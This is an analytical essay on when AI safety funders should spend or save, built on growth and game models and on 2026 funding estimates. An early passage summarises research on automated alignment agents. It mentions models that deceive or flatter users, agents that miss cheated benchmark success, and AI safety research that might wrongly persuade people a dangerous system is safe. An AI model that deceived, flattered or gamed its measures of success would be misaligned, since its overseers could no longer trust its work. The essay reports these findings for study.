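A tenfold return on investments has nearly the same effect as a tenfold fall in the price of research, because both multiply what the saved money can buy. In Forethought's podcast episode, MacAskill and Davidson expect both. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times their money, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. With a tenfold return and research ten times cheaper, the funder in the example spends about 14 now if the risk is 10%, and about 27 if it is 50%. MacAskill's proposal to hold back most of the money is reasonable given such inputs, and the dispute is about the inputs themselves.

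Some experimental evidence supports a large fall in price for one kind of safety work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that look for training methods to fix one known fault at a time, such as deception or flattering the user. The agents reliably improved scores on several safety benchmarks while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The humans had up to eight hours each and only one attempt, whereas the agents could keep testing and improving, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can repeat experiments cheaply than that they have better ideas. The faults were also well understood in advance, and success was measured on fixed benchmarks.

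Work without such benchmarks looks less ready to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how humans direct AI research agents in designing new benchmarks, and found that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding where a piece of work had met its measure of success by cheating, which makes them poor judges of other agents' research.

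The funder in the model counts every unit of research as real progress. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that safety research done by AIs could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone. Their mistakes are likely to be harder to notice than human ones. If only a tenth of the cheap research is sound and people can tell which tenth, the middle row of the table applies instead of the bottom one, and the funder spends 30 now instead of 14. If people can't tell, more research could lower the chance of success, which no value of m represents.

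Some people who expect AI labour to matter want to spend now rather than wait for it. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field over two to three years, because AGI may be close and automated labour is the obvious way to spend so much so quickly. AI has already lowered the price of some tasks, so saving makes sense only to benefit from further falls. Carol N adds that AI can already do many tasks, and that donors should expand its use while people still have some control over it. Giving now also lets donors review past grants and learn which worked before they have far more to give.

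The value of safety research done before AI researchers arrive depends on how it combines with their work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers the common claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AGI, which would make present work marginal. Suppose people have produced 50 units of research by then and AI brings the total to 1,050. If AI simply adds 1,000 units, a tenth less human research lowers the total by 5 units, or 0.5%. If AI instead multiplies the existing research by 21, a tenth less human research lowers the total by 105 units, or 10%. The alarm settings in Cook and Corlouer's model fall between these, since a tenth less existing research lowers output during the alarm by about 3%.

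The experiments so far suggest that different kinds of research need different schedules. Work on known faults with clear tests can wait for cheaper AI labour, if the funder expects to have time to use it. Finding the right problems, building tests and learning to check research done by AI are worth paying for now, because later work depends on them and people still do them better than AI.

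## Spending on recruitment and training as a form of investment

The trained people who find the right problems and check research done by AI can also recruit and train others, so a field's growth can compound much as money does. Dickens assumed a growth rate of 20% a year when he tried this in his program. Two other models represent this growth in more detail.

Nuño Sempere's 2020 draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements*, is about movements that can recruit new members, such as effective altruism. One of its examples is Bill Gates, who can give away his own money or persuade other billionaires to give theirs. Sempere later published a revised version, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, with Trammell, who had mentored the project.

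### Two stocks and three jobs

In the draft, a movement has M dollars and N members. Each member does direct work, recruits, or earns money and donates part of it. The movement spends D dollars a year on direct work and B on recruitment, and invests the rest. Write w for the yearly donation of a member who earns. Then

change in M per year = r × M − D − B + w × (members who earn)

change in N per year = b × (B × members who recruit)^0.22 − 0.05 × N

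The last term means that 5% of members leave each year. The number b sets how easy recruitment is. With Sempere's value of 0.5, five recruiters with $20,000 bring in about six people a year, and doubling both brings in only 36% more. Sempere needs returns to diminish here because, if recruits stayed cheap compared with what they contribute, the best plan would be an almost instantaneous loop of recruitment that "takes over the world".

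The yearly output of direct work is the square root of the product of D and the number of direct workers, so money and people have equal weight. The draft allows other weights, but its examples use these. The value of that output has diminishing returns, with a curvature γ close to 1, so value is nearly logarithmic in output.

### The balance rule

An earner who switches to direct work costs the movement w dollars a year. With the square-root formula, one more direct worker adds as much output as D / (direct workers) extra dollars. In the best plan these two amounts are equal, and the same reasoning applies to recruiters. So

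D / (direct workers) = B / (recruiters) = w

The movement should therefore spend the same amount per person on direct work and recruitment. If ten people do direct work with $1 million and two recruit with $50,000, the movement spends $100,000 per person on direct work and $25,000 per person on recruitment. It could do better by moving money to the recruiters or moving a recruiter to direct work. Sempere calls the rule necessary but not sufficient. It can be used to detect a bad mix of money and people, but a movement with one recruiter can satisfy it as well as a movement with a thousand.

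The movement can value a recruit in the same way. In Sempere's example, a member gives $2,000 a year, donations rise by 3% a year, investments return 6%, and 5% of members leave each year. A new member's future donations are then worth 2,000 / (0.06 − 0.03 + 0.05), or $25,000 today. If nobody left, they would be worth about $67,000. With 5% leaving, the movement should recruit until one more member costs $25,000, however many members it already has.

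### The share of people in direct work

In the long run every quantity grows at a steady rate. Recruitment gets 1% easier each year, and the balance rule makes recruitment spending grow 3 points faster than the number of recruiters, because donations per head grow that fast. If the movement grows at g, the yearly number of recruits must also grow at g, so

g = 1% + 0.22 × (g + 3%) + 0.22 × g

which gives g = 2.96%. Direct spending follows a version of Ramsey's condition and depends on the movement's patience. With a discount rate of 0.5% and a curvature of 1.1, the rates are:

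| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Members | 2.96% |
| Spending on recruitment | 5.96% |
| Spending on direct work | 5.14% |
| Number of recruiters | 2.96% |
| Number of direct workers | 2.14% |

The number of direct workers keeps rising, but more slowly than the movement as a whole, so their share of it tends to zero. Sempere compares this to a Ponzi scheme, because in the limit nearly everyone is recruiting or earning money. The share falls slowly, halving about every 84 years at these rates and about every 3,500 years with a curvature of 0.9, his other example.

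The result is also more sensitive to the investment return than the draft suggests. If investments return 7% instead of 6%, direct spending grows at 6.05% and the number of direct workers at 3.05%, which is faster than the movement grows. Sempere rules this case out because the share of the movement doing direct work cannot rise above 100%, but that limit doesn't imply that the share falls. The movement would instead run out of earners, and the formulas would stop applying.

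Sempere's simulations start with $10 billion and 100,000 members. At first nearly everyone earns money to donate, because money grows faster than donations do, which makes early dollars worth more. The share in direct work later peaks and then declines, while recruiters settle at about 0.5% of the movement. That is hard to reconcile with the model's equations, which give recruiters a long-run share of about 22%. With the same inputs, the equations also imply that the movement spends only about $70,000 on recruitment in the first year, which brings in 13 people while 5,000 leave. The simulation probably contains an error, so the growth rates are safer to use than the simulated shares.

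### What changes when AGI can arrive

The draft includes neither extinction risk nor a date for AGI. Sempere acknowledges that including such risks might favour less patience. A constant hazard rate is easy to add because it works like a higher discount rate. At a hazard of 9% a year, direct spending shrinks by about 3% a year instead of growing by 5%, so it starts much higher.

In this model, a higher chance of AGI doesn't change recruitment spending at all. A recruit is a financial asset worth $25,000, and AGI makes that asset and money in the bank worthless at the same moment, so a higher chance of AGI favors neither. This holds only while some members still earn money to give. The 100,000 members could give $200 million a year between them, and by the balance rule a movement that wants to spend more than that on direct work needs every member doing that work. From then on, a recruit is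 valuable for the work they do, so it matters whether they can do it before AGI arrives.

Sempere and Trammell's revised version lets the movement hire people as well as recruit them, and its discount rate includes the risk of existential catastrophe. They find that the number of members approaches a constant if the movement is "patient", meaning that its discount rate is below r minus the product of labour productivity growth and the curvature. With the draft's values, that threshold is 6% − 3% × 1.1, or 2.7%. If the chance of AGI is the only reason to discount, a movement is patient only when the median wait for AGI is longer than about 26 years. A funder who expects AGI in eight years is far outside that range, so neither version's long-run results apply to them.

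### Capacity that direct work uses up

Cook and Corlouer include an AGI date in their alternate model, which they describe in an appendix to their post. It has one stock of things that grow, called capacity or K, which includes money, people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The funder uses up capacity at a rate x to do direct work, such as putting safety ideas into current AI systems or asking policymakers for favours. Direct work builds a second stock, C, that soon loses its value:

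change in K per year = r(t) × K − x

change in C per year = c(t) × x^0.3 − 0.5 × C

Only C raises the chance of success directly, through another S-shaped curve. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first, slowing towards 20%. The factor c(t) again makes work more expensive as competition grows, but it never falls below 0.5, since much direct work has no competitors. Cook and Corlouer set the difficulty by estimating the chance of success this year if the funder had spent half its capacity over one year. They use 50% for the easy case, 25% for medium and 10% for hard.

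The best schedule uses up to about 3% of capacity a year on direct work if the median AGI date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. These rates are low because capacity grows quickly. Capacity left alone from 2022 grows about 97-fold by 2040, so an effort that takes half of the 2022 capacity takes about half a percent of the 2040 capacity, or about 1% after allowing for competition.

The 3% also can't be compared with the 12% a year that the main model recommends for a 2040 median. The main model counts a grant to train new researchers as spending, while the alternate model counts it as part of the growth in capacity. The alternate model gives weak support at best to Cook and Corlouer's finding that funders should spend faster, though they say that both models support it. A funder could follow the alternate model and still give away a large share of its money each year, if most of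 the grants build the field.

### Why the greatest effort comes late

In all the results, the greatest effort begins after the most likely arrival date of AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls, after discounting. One commenter on their post found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it was absurd enough to discredit the model.

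This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the most likely date in a log-normal forecast is long before the median. The table shows this for the three forecasts in the alternate model. That model's 2030 forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2040, so it is wider than the main model's 2030 forecast.

| Median date | Most likely year | Chance that AGI has arrived by then | Fastest yearly fall in the density afterwards |
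|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 2024 | 11% | 13.5% |
| 2040 | about 2027 | 13% | 5.7% |
| 2050 | about 2033 | 17% | 3.6% |

If a funder's median date for AGI is 2040 and it waits until after 2027 to start direct work, there is only a 13% chance that AGI arrives first. Starting in the single most likely year for AGI would use up capacity even though AGI would probably arrive later, and direct work done then would be nearly worthless by 2035.

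The last column is more troubling. Capacity always grows by at least 20% a year, while the density never falls by more than 13.5% and the discount rate adds only 2 points. Waiting therefore looks better at every date until the success curve flattens and more direct work stops helping. The late effort depends almost entirely on the assumption that capacity keeps growing this fast, which would make unspent capacity about 16 million times larger in 2100 than in 2022. If capacity consisted only of people, a field of 500 would grow to as many people as are alive today. The commenter was right to suspect the model, but the problem is the assumed growth rate, not the late peak.

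The funder also does little direct work at first because the forecast probability of AGI starts at zero. Cook and Corlouer accept that assigning some probability to AGI in the next few years would raise early spending.

### Is 40% a year plausible?

Cook and Corlouer give no measurement to support their 40% growth rate. They cite an estimate that effective altruism's funding, which is one part of capacity, grew by 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, reaching about $46 billion. But they put the total at $32.3 billion in mid-2022, so funding fell by about 30% within a year, even before FTX collapsed. They guess that research spending had been growing by 25% a year, well below 40%.

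Growth in the number of experienced people is a better guide to how fast capacity can grow than growth in grants, because people take longest to produce. Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending grew by about 50% a year between 2021 and 2025, but grants measure how fast a funder uses its capacity, and they can grow for years while the supply of experienced people hardly changes. Coefficient Giving's recruiting appeal describes a shortage of grantmaking staff, which suggests that the number of experienced people has grown more slowly than the money.

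Training time slows this growth further, and neither model includes it. In Cook and Corlouer's equation, new capacity can immediately produce more capacity. If each working member brings in 0.4 recruits a year, but recruits need two years of training before they can work or train others, the field grows by just under 25% a year instead of 40%. With four years of training, it grows by 19%. At 0.2 recruits per member a year, two years of training lowers growth from 20% to 15%.

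With slower growth in capacity, it would be best to do direct work earlier. If growth were 25% a year at first, slowing towards 10%, capacity in 2040 would be about 12 times its 2022 level, and the same effort would use about eight times as large a share of it as under faster growth. From about 2027, the probability density of the 2030 forecast would then fall faster than capacity grew, so waiting would stop being worthwhile even before the success curve flattened.

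### When recruiting beats direct work

*How valuable is movement growth?*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Project, points out that building a movement can't always be better than direct work, because a field that only recruits achieves nothing. How long recruiting remains worthwhile depends on the chance that AGI won't arrive before the recruits are ready.

Suppose a programme takes a share f of the field's working time for n years and then leaves the field twice as large. The n years run from today until the recruits work at full speed, so they include training. Assume a constant hazard rate, progress that lasts, and a success curve that is close to a straight line. Let S be the chance that AGI has not arrived after n years. Expected working time before year n is then proportional to 1 − S, and expected working time afterwards is proportional to S. The programme beats direct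 work if

(2^η − 1) × S > (1 − (1 − f)^η) × (1 − S)

The left side is the extra progress that the larger field makes later, and the right side is the progress the field gives up in the meantime.

If the whole field recruits (f = 1) and returns don't diminish (η = 1), the condition is S > 1/2, so a programme that doubles the field in n years is worthwhile only if n is shorter than the median wait for AGI. If η = 0.3, doubling the field increases progress by only 23%, and the chance that AGI takes longer than n years must exceed 81%.

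A real programme takes up only part of the field's time, and this changes the results considerably. The table uses η = 0.3, and its last two columns show the longest programme that is still worthwhile.

| Share of the field's time used | New workers needed per person-share diverted | Chance of no AGI needed | Longest programme, median wait 4 years | Longest programme, median wait 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
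| 100% | 1 | 81% | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 2 | 45% | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |
| 20% | 5 | 22% | 8.8 years | 17.5 years |
| 10% | 10 | 12% | 12.3 years | 24.6 years |

Even with Kokotajlo's four-year median, a programme that takes a fifth of the field's time can run for almost nine years and still come out ahead. The second column is harder to achieve because it requires each recruiter to produce five full-time workers. Sempere's example of five recruiters who bring in about six people a year is easily good enough, but those recruits only have to donate $2,000 a year, and an AI safety researcher takes much longer to train. If half the recruits drop out, so that the field grows by only 50%, the required chance for a programme using a fifth of the field's time rises from 22% to 33%.

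The kind of direct work also matters if AGI is likely to arrive soon after the programme ends, because work that fades may be worth little by then. In a simple case, f = 1, η = 1 and the programme is a choice between working now and working later. Recruiting is then better if S is above 1 / (3 − k), where k is the share of today's work that survives to the later date. Work that fades at a continuous rate of 50% a year keeps 14% of its value after four years, so the required chance is 35%, compared with 50% for work that doesn't fade.

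Cook and Corlouer's alternate model, in which nearly all capacity is left to grow, is close to the first row of the table. At 20% growth, capacity doubles in about three and a half years, and putting nearly all of it into growth is worthwhile only if the median forecast for AGI is more than about twelve years away. The 2040 and 2050 forecasts met that condition in 2022. Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't, even at 40% growth, where the threshold is about six years.

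## Several funders, and money that arrives or disappears later

The models so far assume that one planner controls all the money. In reality, each donor controls only a share and can see what the others do. A donor who expects AGI late may do best to spend nothing for years, even though they would start at once if they were the only donor.

### A patient and an impatient funder

Trammell models two funders who pay for the same good. Each has a fixed budget and will eventually spend all of it on this good, so neither can gain by keeping money for itself. The benefit at any moment depends on their combined spending. The funders differ only in their discount rate δ. Trammell writes about patience, but if the hazard is constant, a disagreement about when AGI will arrive has the same effect, because the hazard is part of δ.

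Suppose each funder has $1 billion, money grows at 7% a year, η is 0.3 and d is 1%. The impatient funder puts the hazard at 9% a year, so acting alone it would spend 11.3% of its money each year. The patient funder puts the hazard at 4% and, acting alone, would spend 4.1%.

In the first case, both funders announce their plans at the same time. The patient funder wants the two of them together to spend 4.1% of their combined $2,000 million, or $83 million a year, at the start. The impatient funder alone spends more than that. The patient funder therefore thinks the field is already spending too fast and that its own money would do more good later, so it saves everything.

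Because the impatient funder can count on the patient one to pay for the later years, it has no reason to keep money for them. It starts at $154 million a year instead of the $113 million it would spend alone. Its money lasts 11.7 years, and then the patient funder takes over. Total spending is the same just before and just after the handover. If it jumped up, the patient funder would gain by starting a little sooner, and if it dropped, the impatient funder would gain by saving some money for later.

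If the impatient funder commits first, it brings spending forward, knowing that once its own money is gone, the patient funder will have to fund the work alone. It starts at $196 million a year and runs out after 7.6 years, when total spending falls by half, from $142 million a year to $70 million. The impatient funder is better off than if both had planned simultaneously, and the patient funder is worse off.

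In the full game, both funders continuously see each other's spending and can revise their plans. This game has many equilibria (pairs of plans that neither funder wants to change alone). Trammell proves that only one of them always divides time between the funders in this way, and that it gives the same schedule as when the impatient funder commits first. It is also the only equilibrium that matches behaviour in a game with a distant but definite end. Only spending commits a funder, because it can reverse a decision to save but cannot take back money it has spent.

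The wait depends on who holds the money.

| Patient funder's share of all the money | Wait before it spends, simultaneous plans | Wait, impatient funder first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 12 years | 8 years |
| 90% | 2 years | 1 year |

In the model, a small patient funder among impatient ones should apparently wait 23 years before spending anything, because early dollars add so little to what the others are spending. This is the best plan even though, by the funder's own forecast, there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives before then. The result assumes that the hazard of AGI arriving stays at 4% a year for decades.

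Even a small disagreement about the hazard leads the more patient funder to leave all the early spending to the other. If each were the only funder, the patient one, believing the hazard was 8%, would spend at a rate of 9.9%, and the other, believing it was 9%, would spend at 11.3%. When both are present with equal budgets, the patient one spends nothing for about six years.

The impatient funder might instead ignore the other's money, perhaps because it doubts the money will ever appear, and spend 11.3% of its own fund every year. With equal budgets, the patient funder then waits 4.8 years before topping up total spending. It would start immediately if it held more than 63% of the money.

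American charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. If the patient funder has to do this from the start, the impatient one stretches its own money over 22 years in response, so total spending at the start rises only from $196 million to $205 million a year. The rule can still do the patient funder serious harm. Trammell shows that as the patient funder's share of the money shrinks towards zero, a binding minimum becomes almost as bad for it as losing the whole fund, since its money was valuable only for the years after the others had finished spending.

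Both funders can do better by making a deal, because neither likes the sudden halving of spending at the handover. Trammell proves that they can sustain any outcome both prefer to the divided schedule, since each can threaten to return to that schedule if the other breaks the deal. His proof assumes that each can see exactly what the other spends.

### How close AI safety is to a single funder

Commenting on Cook and Corlouer's post, Trammell wrote that their approach was largely on the right track for a funder who controls the entire AI safety budget and whose choices do not affect what AI developers do. A funder who controls only part of the budget has to model the problem as a game, he wrote, and the game soon becomes unsolvable as complications are added. His own work had used a simple game, which was partly why his conclusions differed from theirs. He did not know whether treating AI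 safety funders as one big actor was a close enough approximation, but thought it might well be.

Cook called this a fair point. The project had begun with funding to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale, which had pretty much one large funder. He thought the single-funder approximation also worked for AI risk as a whole, because the donors share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe and, he guessed, their work did not much change how the AI companies behave.

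Sharing a goal does little to protect funders from a bad joint schedule. The two funders in Trammell's game have exactly the same goal, but they disagree about timing and end up with a schedule that neither would choose for the whole budget. Real donors disagree about timing too. For example, Carol N and MacAskill dispute how much a large donor should spend by the end of 2029.

Cook's approximation is also weaker than it was. The table totals the amounts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

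| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform for joint grants | 0 | 45 |
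| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%. But donors increasingly pool their decisions, which makes their combined funding more like a single budget. Coefficient reorganised itself in November 2025 into funds that outside donors can join, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round this year.

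### The spending rate in 2026

The 2026 total is uncertain. An earlier version of the *AI safety funder bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Within months, the Longview figure nearly halved and the Survival and Flourishing Fund figure doubled. The $1 billion for Coefficient covers catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient will give away about $2 billion in 2026, roughly half of it to global health charities. The other billion has to cover everything else it funds, so AI safety probably gets less than $1 billion. In the November bulletin, Coefficient's two public grant lists totaled $287 million for the year so far, but they leave out at least one grant of $160 million.

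Nobody publishes how much money there is for AI safety. The wiki page *Longtermist Funders* gives the best available figure, a rough estimate that Moskovitz's wealth is about $17 billion. The spending rate then depends on how much of that he intends for AI safety.

| Share of the $17 billion meant for AI safety | Pot | Rate if Coefficient gives $1 billion | Rate if it gives $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
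| 15%, Cook and Corlouer's guess for 2022 | $2.55 billion | 39% | 20% |
| Half | $8.5 billion | 12% | 6% |
| All | $17 billion | 6% | 3% |

In 2022 Cook and Corlouer estimated the community's spending rate at 3% at most. Today only the most extreme assumptions in the table give a rate that low. The other assumptions give rates within the 5% to 35% range that Cook and Corlouer recommended, or slightly above it.

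### Adding new donors to the money equation

In Cook and Corlouer's main model the pot grows only in proportion to its own size, which fits interest well and a new billionaire badly. They suggest an extra term φ(t), the money that arrives from new donors at time t:

change in M per year = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I + φ(t)

The term could represent a steady stream of money or money that arrives at random times. Either way, it makes saving less attractive, because a dollar saved today will be spent alongside new funders' money, when the best projects already have funding.

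The two-period example shows the size of the effect. Let new donors bring F before the later period. Later spending is then y = 1.07 × (100 − x) + F, and the condition for the best split is unchanged, with y equal to 0.948 times x. Solving for x gives

x = (107 + F) / 2.018

as long as the answer is no more than 100, since the funder cannot spend money that it does not have yet.

| New money expected before the later period | Best amount to spend now, out of 100 |
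|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| 20, certain | 63 |
| 50, certain | 78 |
| 95 or more, certain | 100 |
| 100, with a 50% chance | 65 |

A 50% chance of 100 is worth 50 on average, but it justifies far less extra spending than a certain 50. If the money doesn't come, the funder has little left for the later period, when each dollar would have bought a lot. Counting on the money is also a worse mistake than ignoring it. With a 50% chance of 100, a funder that ignores the new donors and spends 53 loses less than half a percent of expected progress, while one that treats their money as certain and spends everything loses 15%.

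In preliminary experiments, Cook and Corlouer added a known stream of new funders, whose size they do not give, and doubted that it would substantially change their recommendations. This may be partly because their growth rate, which starts at 20% a year, already includes persuading new people to give. If the inflow is large and nearly certain, their conclusion looks wrong about the schedule, since the best amount to spend now rises from 53 to 100. It is closer to right about the loss from ignoring the inflow, because a funder that still spends 53 when an inflow of 100 is certain loses only 3%.

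### How much new money might come

Most of the 2026 estimates go back to one calculation in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). Ransohoff counted three sources of money at May's company valuations. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and she assumed that they own 13% of the company, so their pledges were worth about $90 billion. She attributed another $60 billion to Anthropic's employees. Giving away 10% of this $370 billion each year would provide $37 billion a year for all causes. If valuations doubled and the rate rose to 15%, the total would be near $100 billion a year.

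Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also gave a figure of $40 billion a year in an interview, but TNW traces it back to Ransohoff, so it is not an independent estimate. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10% as a reasonable rate but stresses that both inputs depend on two volatile companies. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Hughes-Smith (2026) would not "bet the farm" on the figures, given the record of the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their wealth.

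Only a fraction would go to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum scenario by PierreChuzeville (2026), tries to estimate how much. It starts with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation (the same 26% stake) and $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders, then makes assumptions about when the owners can sell, how much they pay out and which causes they choose. In this scenario, AI safety funding from the two sources jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays there until 2035. The jump occurs in one year because the scenario assumes that both stakes become easy to sell in 2028. PierreChuzeville says it is not a forecast.

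In the scenario, the field also uses only $0.92 billion well in 2028, leaving about $20 billion unspent by 2032. This part looks too pessimistic. It starts from $0.22 billion of AI safety funding in 2025, less than half of the bulletin's total, although its definition of AI safety may be stricter. Donors already expect to give twice the 2028 figure in 2026, though it is unclear whether they can spend it well.

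If the $6.84 billion arrived on top of present giving, yearly spending would be 4.7 times what it is now. With η = 0.3, the last dollar spent in 2028 would then buy about a third as much progress as the last dollar spent in 2026, so money saved for those two years would have to triple to buy as much. If the field could not absorb the new money, saved money would also have to wait to be spent. That possibility makes it more valuable to train grantmakers and researchers before the money comes.

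The founders' pledge shows how much these figures move.

| Date | Basis | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Valuation of $350 billion | "tens of billions" |
| May 2026 | Valuation of $900 billion, founders own 13% | about $90 billion |
| October 2026 | Latest private share price | nearly $80 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing at $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |

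The January figure comes from Fortune (2026), the May figure from Ransohoff, and the October figure from Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports both the valuation and the pledge for November. If 80% of the founders' shares is worth $112 billion, the founders own a little over 9% of the company, and Ransohoff's estimate for May should have been about $67 billion. However, she did not count the 5% of Anthropic's shares that the company now plans to put into a public benefit fund, worth about $75 billion at the listing price.

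None of this money is secure. Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw the pledge and that its value depends on the share price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

### What the collapse of FTX did to the pot

Cook and Corlouer had a pot of this kind. Of the money they counted in October 2022, 53% was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed when his company FTX went bankrupt the following month. Taking the same 53% off their $4,000 million pot for AI safety leaves about $1,900 million. (Taking 15% of the surviving money gives $2,300 million instead, but they had rounded the $4,000 million down from about $4,850 million.)

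If a funder sets its spending as a share of the pot, spending adjusts to such a loss automatically. At 12% a year, it drops from $480 million to $228 million. But grantees plan in dollars. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a smaller pot calls for a lower spending rate, yet a funder that had promised $480 million a year for several years would now have to spend 25% of what was left, which is far too fast, or break its promises.

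A donor whose fortune is at risk should spend faster. A yearly chance f of losing the whole fund lowers the value of saved money in the same way as a yearly chance of AGI, so f is added to δ. With f at 5%, the constant-hazard rule raises the spending rate from 11.3% to 18.4% a year. Bankman-Fried's grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, had given about $31 million to AI work before the collapse. Assuming that at least a tenth of the fund's budget was meant for AI, Cook estimated that this was no more than 1.9% of the money it had for that purpose, and the rest funded nothing.

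The other donors face the opposite problem, since their money is what remains if the risky fortune disappears. The group as a whole should therefore spend the risky money first. In the two-period example the best plan spends 53 out of 100 now, which happens to be the FTX share of the 2022 total, so the group could have used up the risky money without changing its schedule at all. Suppose that the fortune has a one in five chance of collapsing before the later period. Spending the safe money first and leaving the risky money for later would cost 9% of expected progress. (The advantage is smaller if creditors of a bankrupt donor can demand grants back.)

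Only part of the risky money, the new AI fortunes, can be spent first because much of it is still locked up. Until it is free, the spending has to come from the safe money of donors such as Moskovitz, whose wealth comes mostly from Facebook. These donors have good reason to spend somewhat faster than they would if no new donors were expected, but not to empty the fund.

TNW warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for checking AI systems will shrink just when the case for checking them gets stronger. That would be true if a serious accident caused the crash. If shares fell because progress had stalled, AGI would probably be further away, so the donors would have more time to spend their smaller budget.

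## Choosing which arrival date to prepare for

Many donors choose one arrival date to prepare for instead of solving for a full spending schedule. They take a few possible dates, estimate how likely each one is and how much good they could do if AGI arrived then, and multiply the two numbers. They prepare for the date with the highest result. People in the field use "leverage" to mean the good a funder or researcher could do if AGI arrived on a given date.

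### Ord's reasons to work early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave nearsightedness as his main reason to delay research on specific risks. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation was the better approach, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

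Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Changing course is worth more before a field has gone far in the wrong direction, and new skills or a better-run organisation are useful for longer. Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also described serial depth, meaning that some research has steps that must be done in order, so adding many people late cannot make up for lost years. He was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

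He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Those guesses assumed a long wait, as the surveys he used put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050. If AGI is five years away, researchers can see the problem more clearly and growth has less time to compound, so both reasons for delaying research are weaker.

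A reader replied the next day with a consideration Ord had left out. If AI might come in 10 years or in 50, and most safety research will happen after the twentieth year, someone working now does a much larger share of the total research in the 10-year case.

### A ratio for early and late arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the same argument into a formula. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years.

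He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Each tenfold increase in total work then adds roughly the same amount to the chance of success, so one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/w, where w is all the work that the problem will receive before the deadline. Write p for the probability of a scenario and n for how useful today's work would be in it, given nearsightedness. Then

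value of early-scenario work / value of late-scenario work = (p_early / p_late) × (n_early / n_late) × (w_late / w_early)

This version assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's other version assumes the opposite, that the field grows exponentially and builds on itself. If somebody increases all the work done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher for ever, which adds the same amount to the chance of success whenever the deadline comes. A unit of work is then worth more on the problem with less past work, h:

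value of early-scenario work / value of late-scenario work = (p_early / p_late) × (h_late / h_early)

He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Usefulness of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work before the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
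| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct formula gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 and the growth formula gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work aimed at early AI is therefore about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI for its direct effect, but work aimed at late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable for the growth it causes. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere in between and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI. He suspected that people avoid this work because it will probably look like a waste of time afterwards.

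The estimates vary too widely to support more than that. The direct formula gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate in every row and about 150 with the highest. The result also depends on the assumption that success rises with the logarithm of total work. If success instead rose with total work to the power 0.3, ten times as much work would lower the value of a unit fivefold, not tenfold, and the 3.3 would become 1.7.

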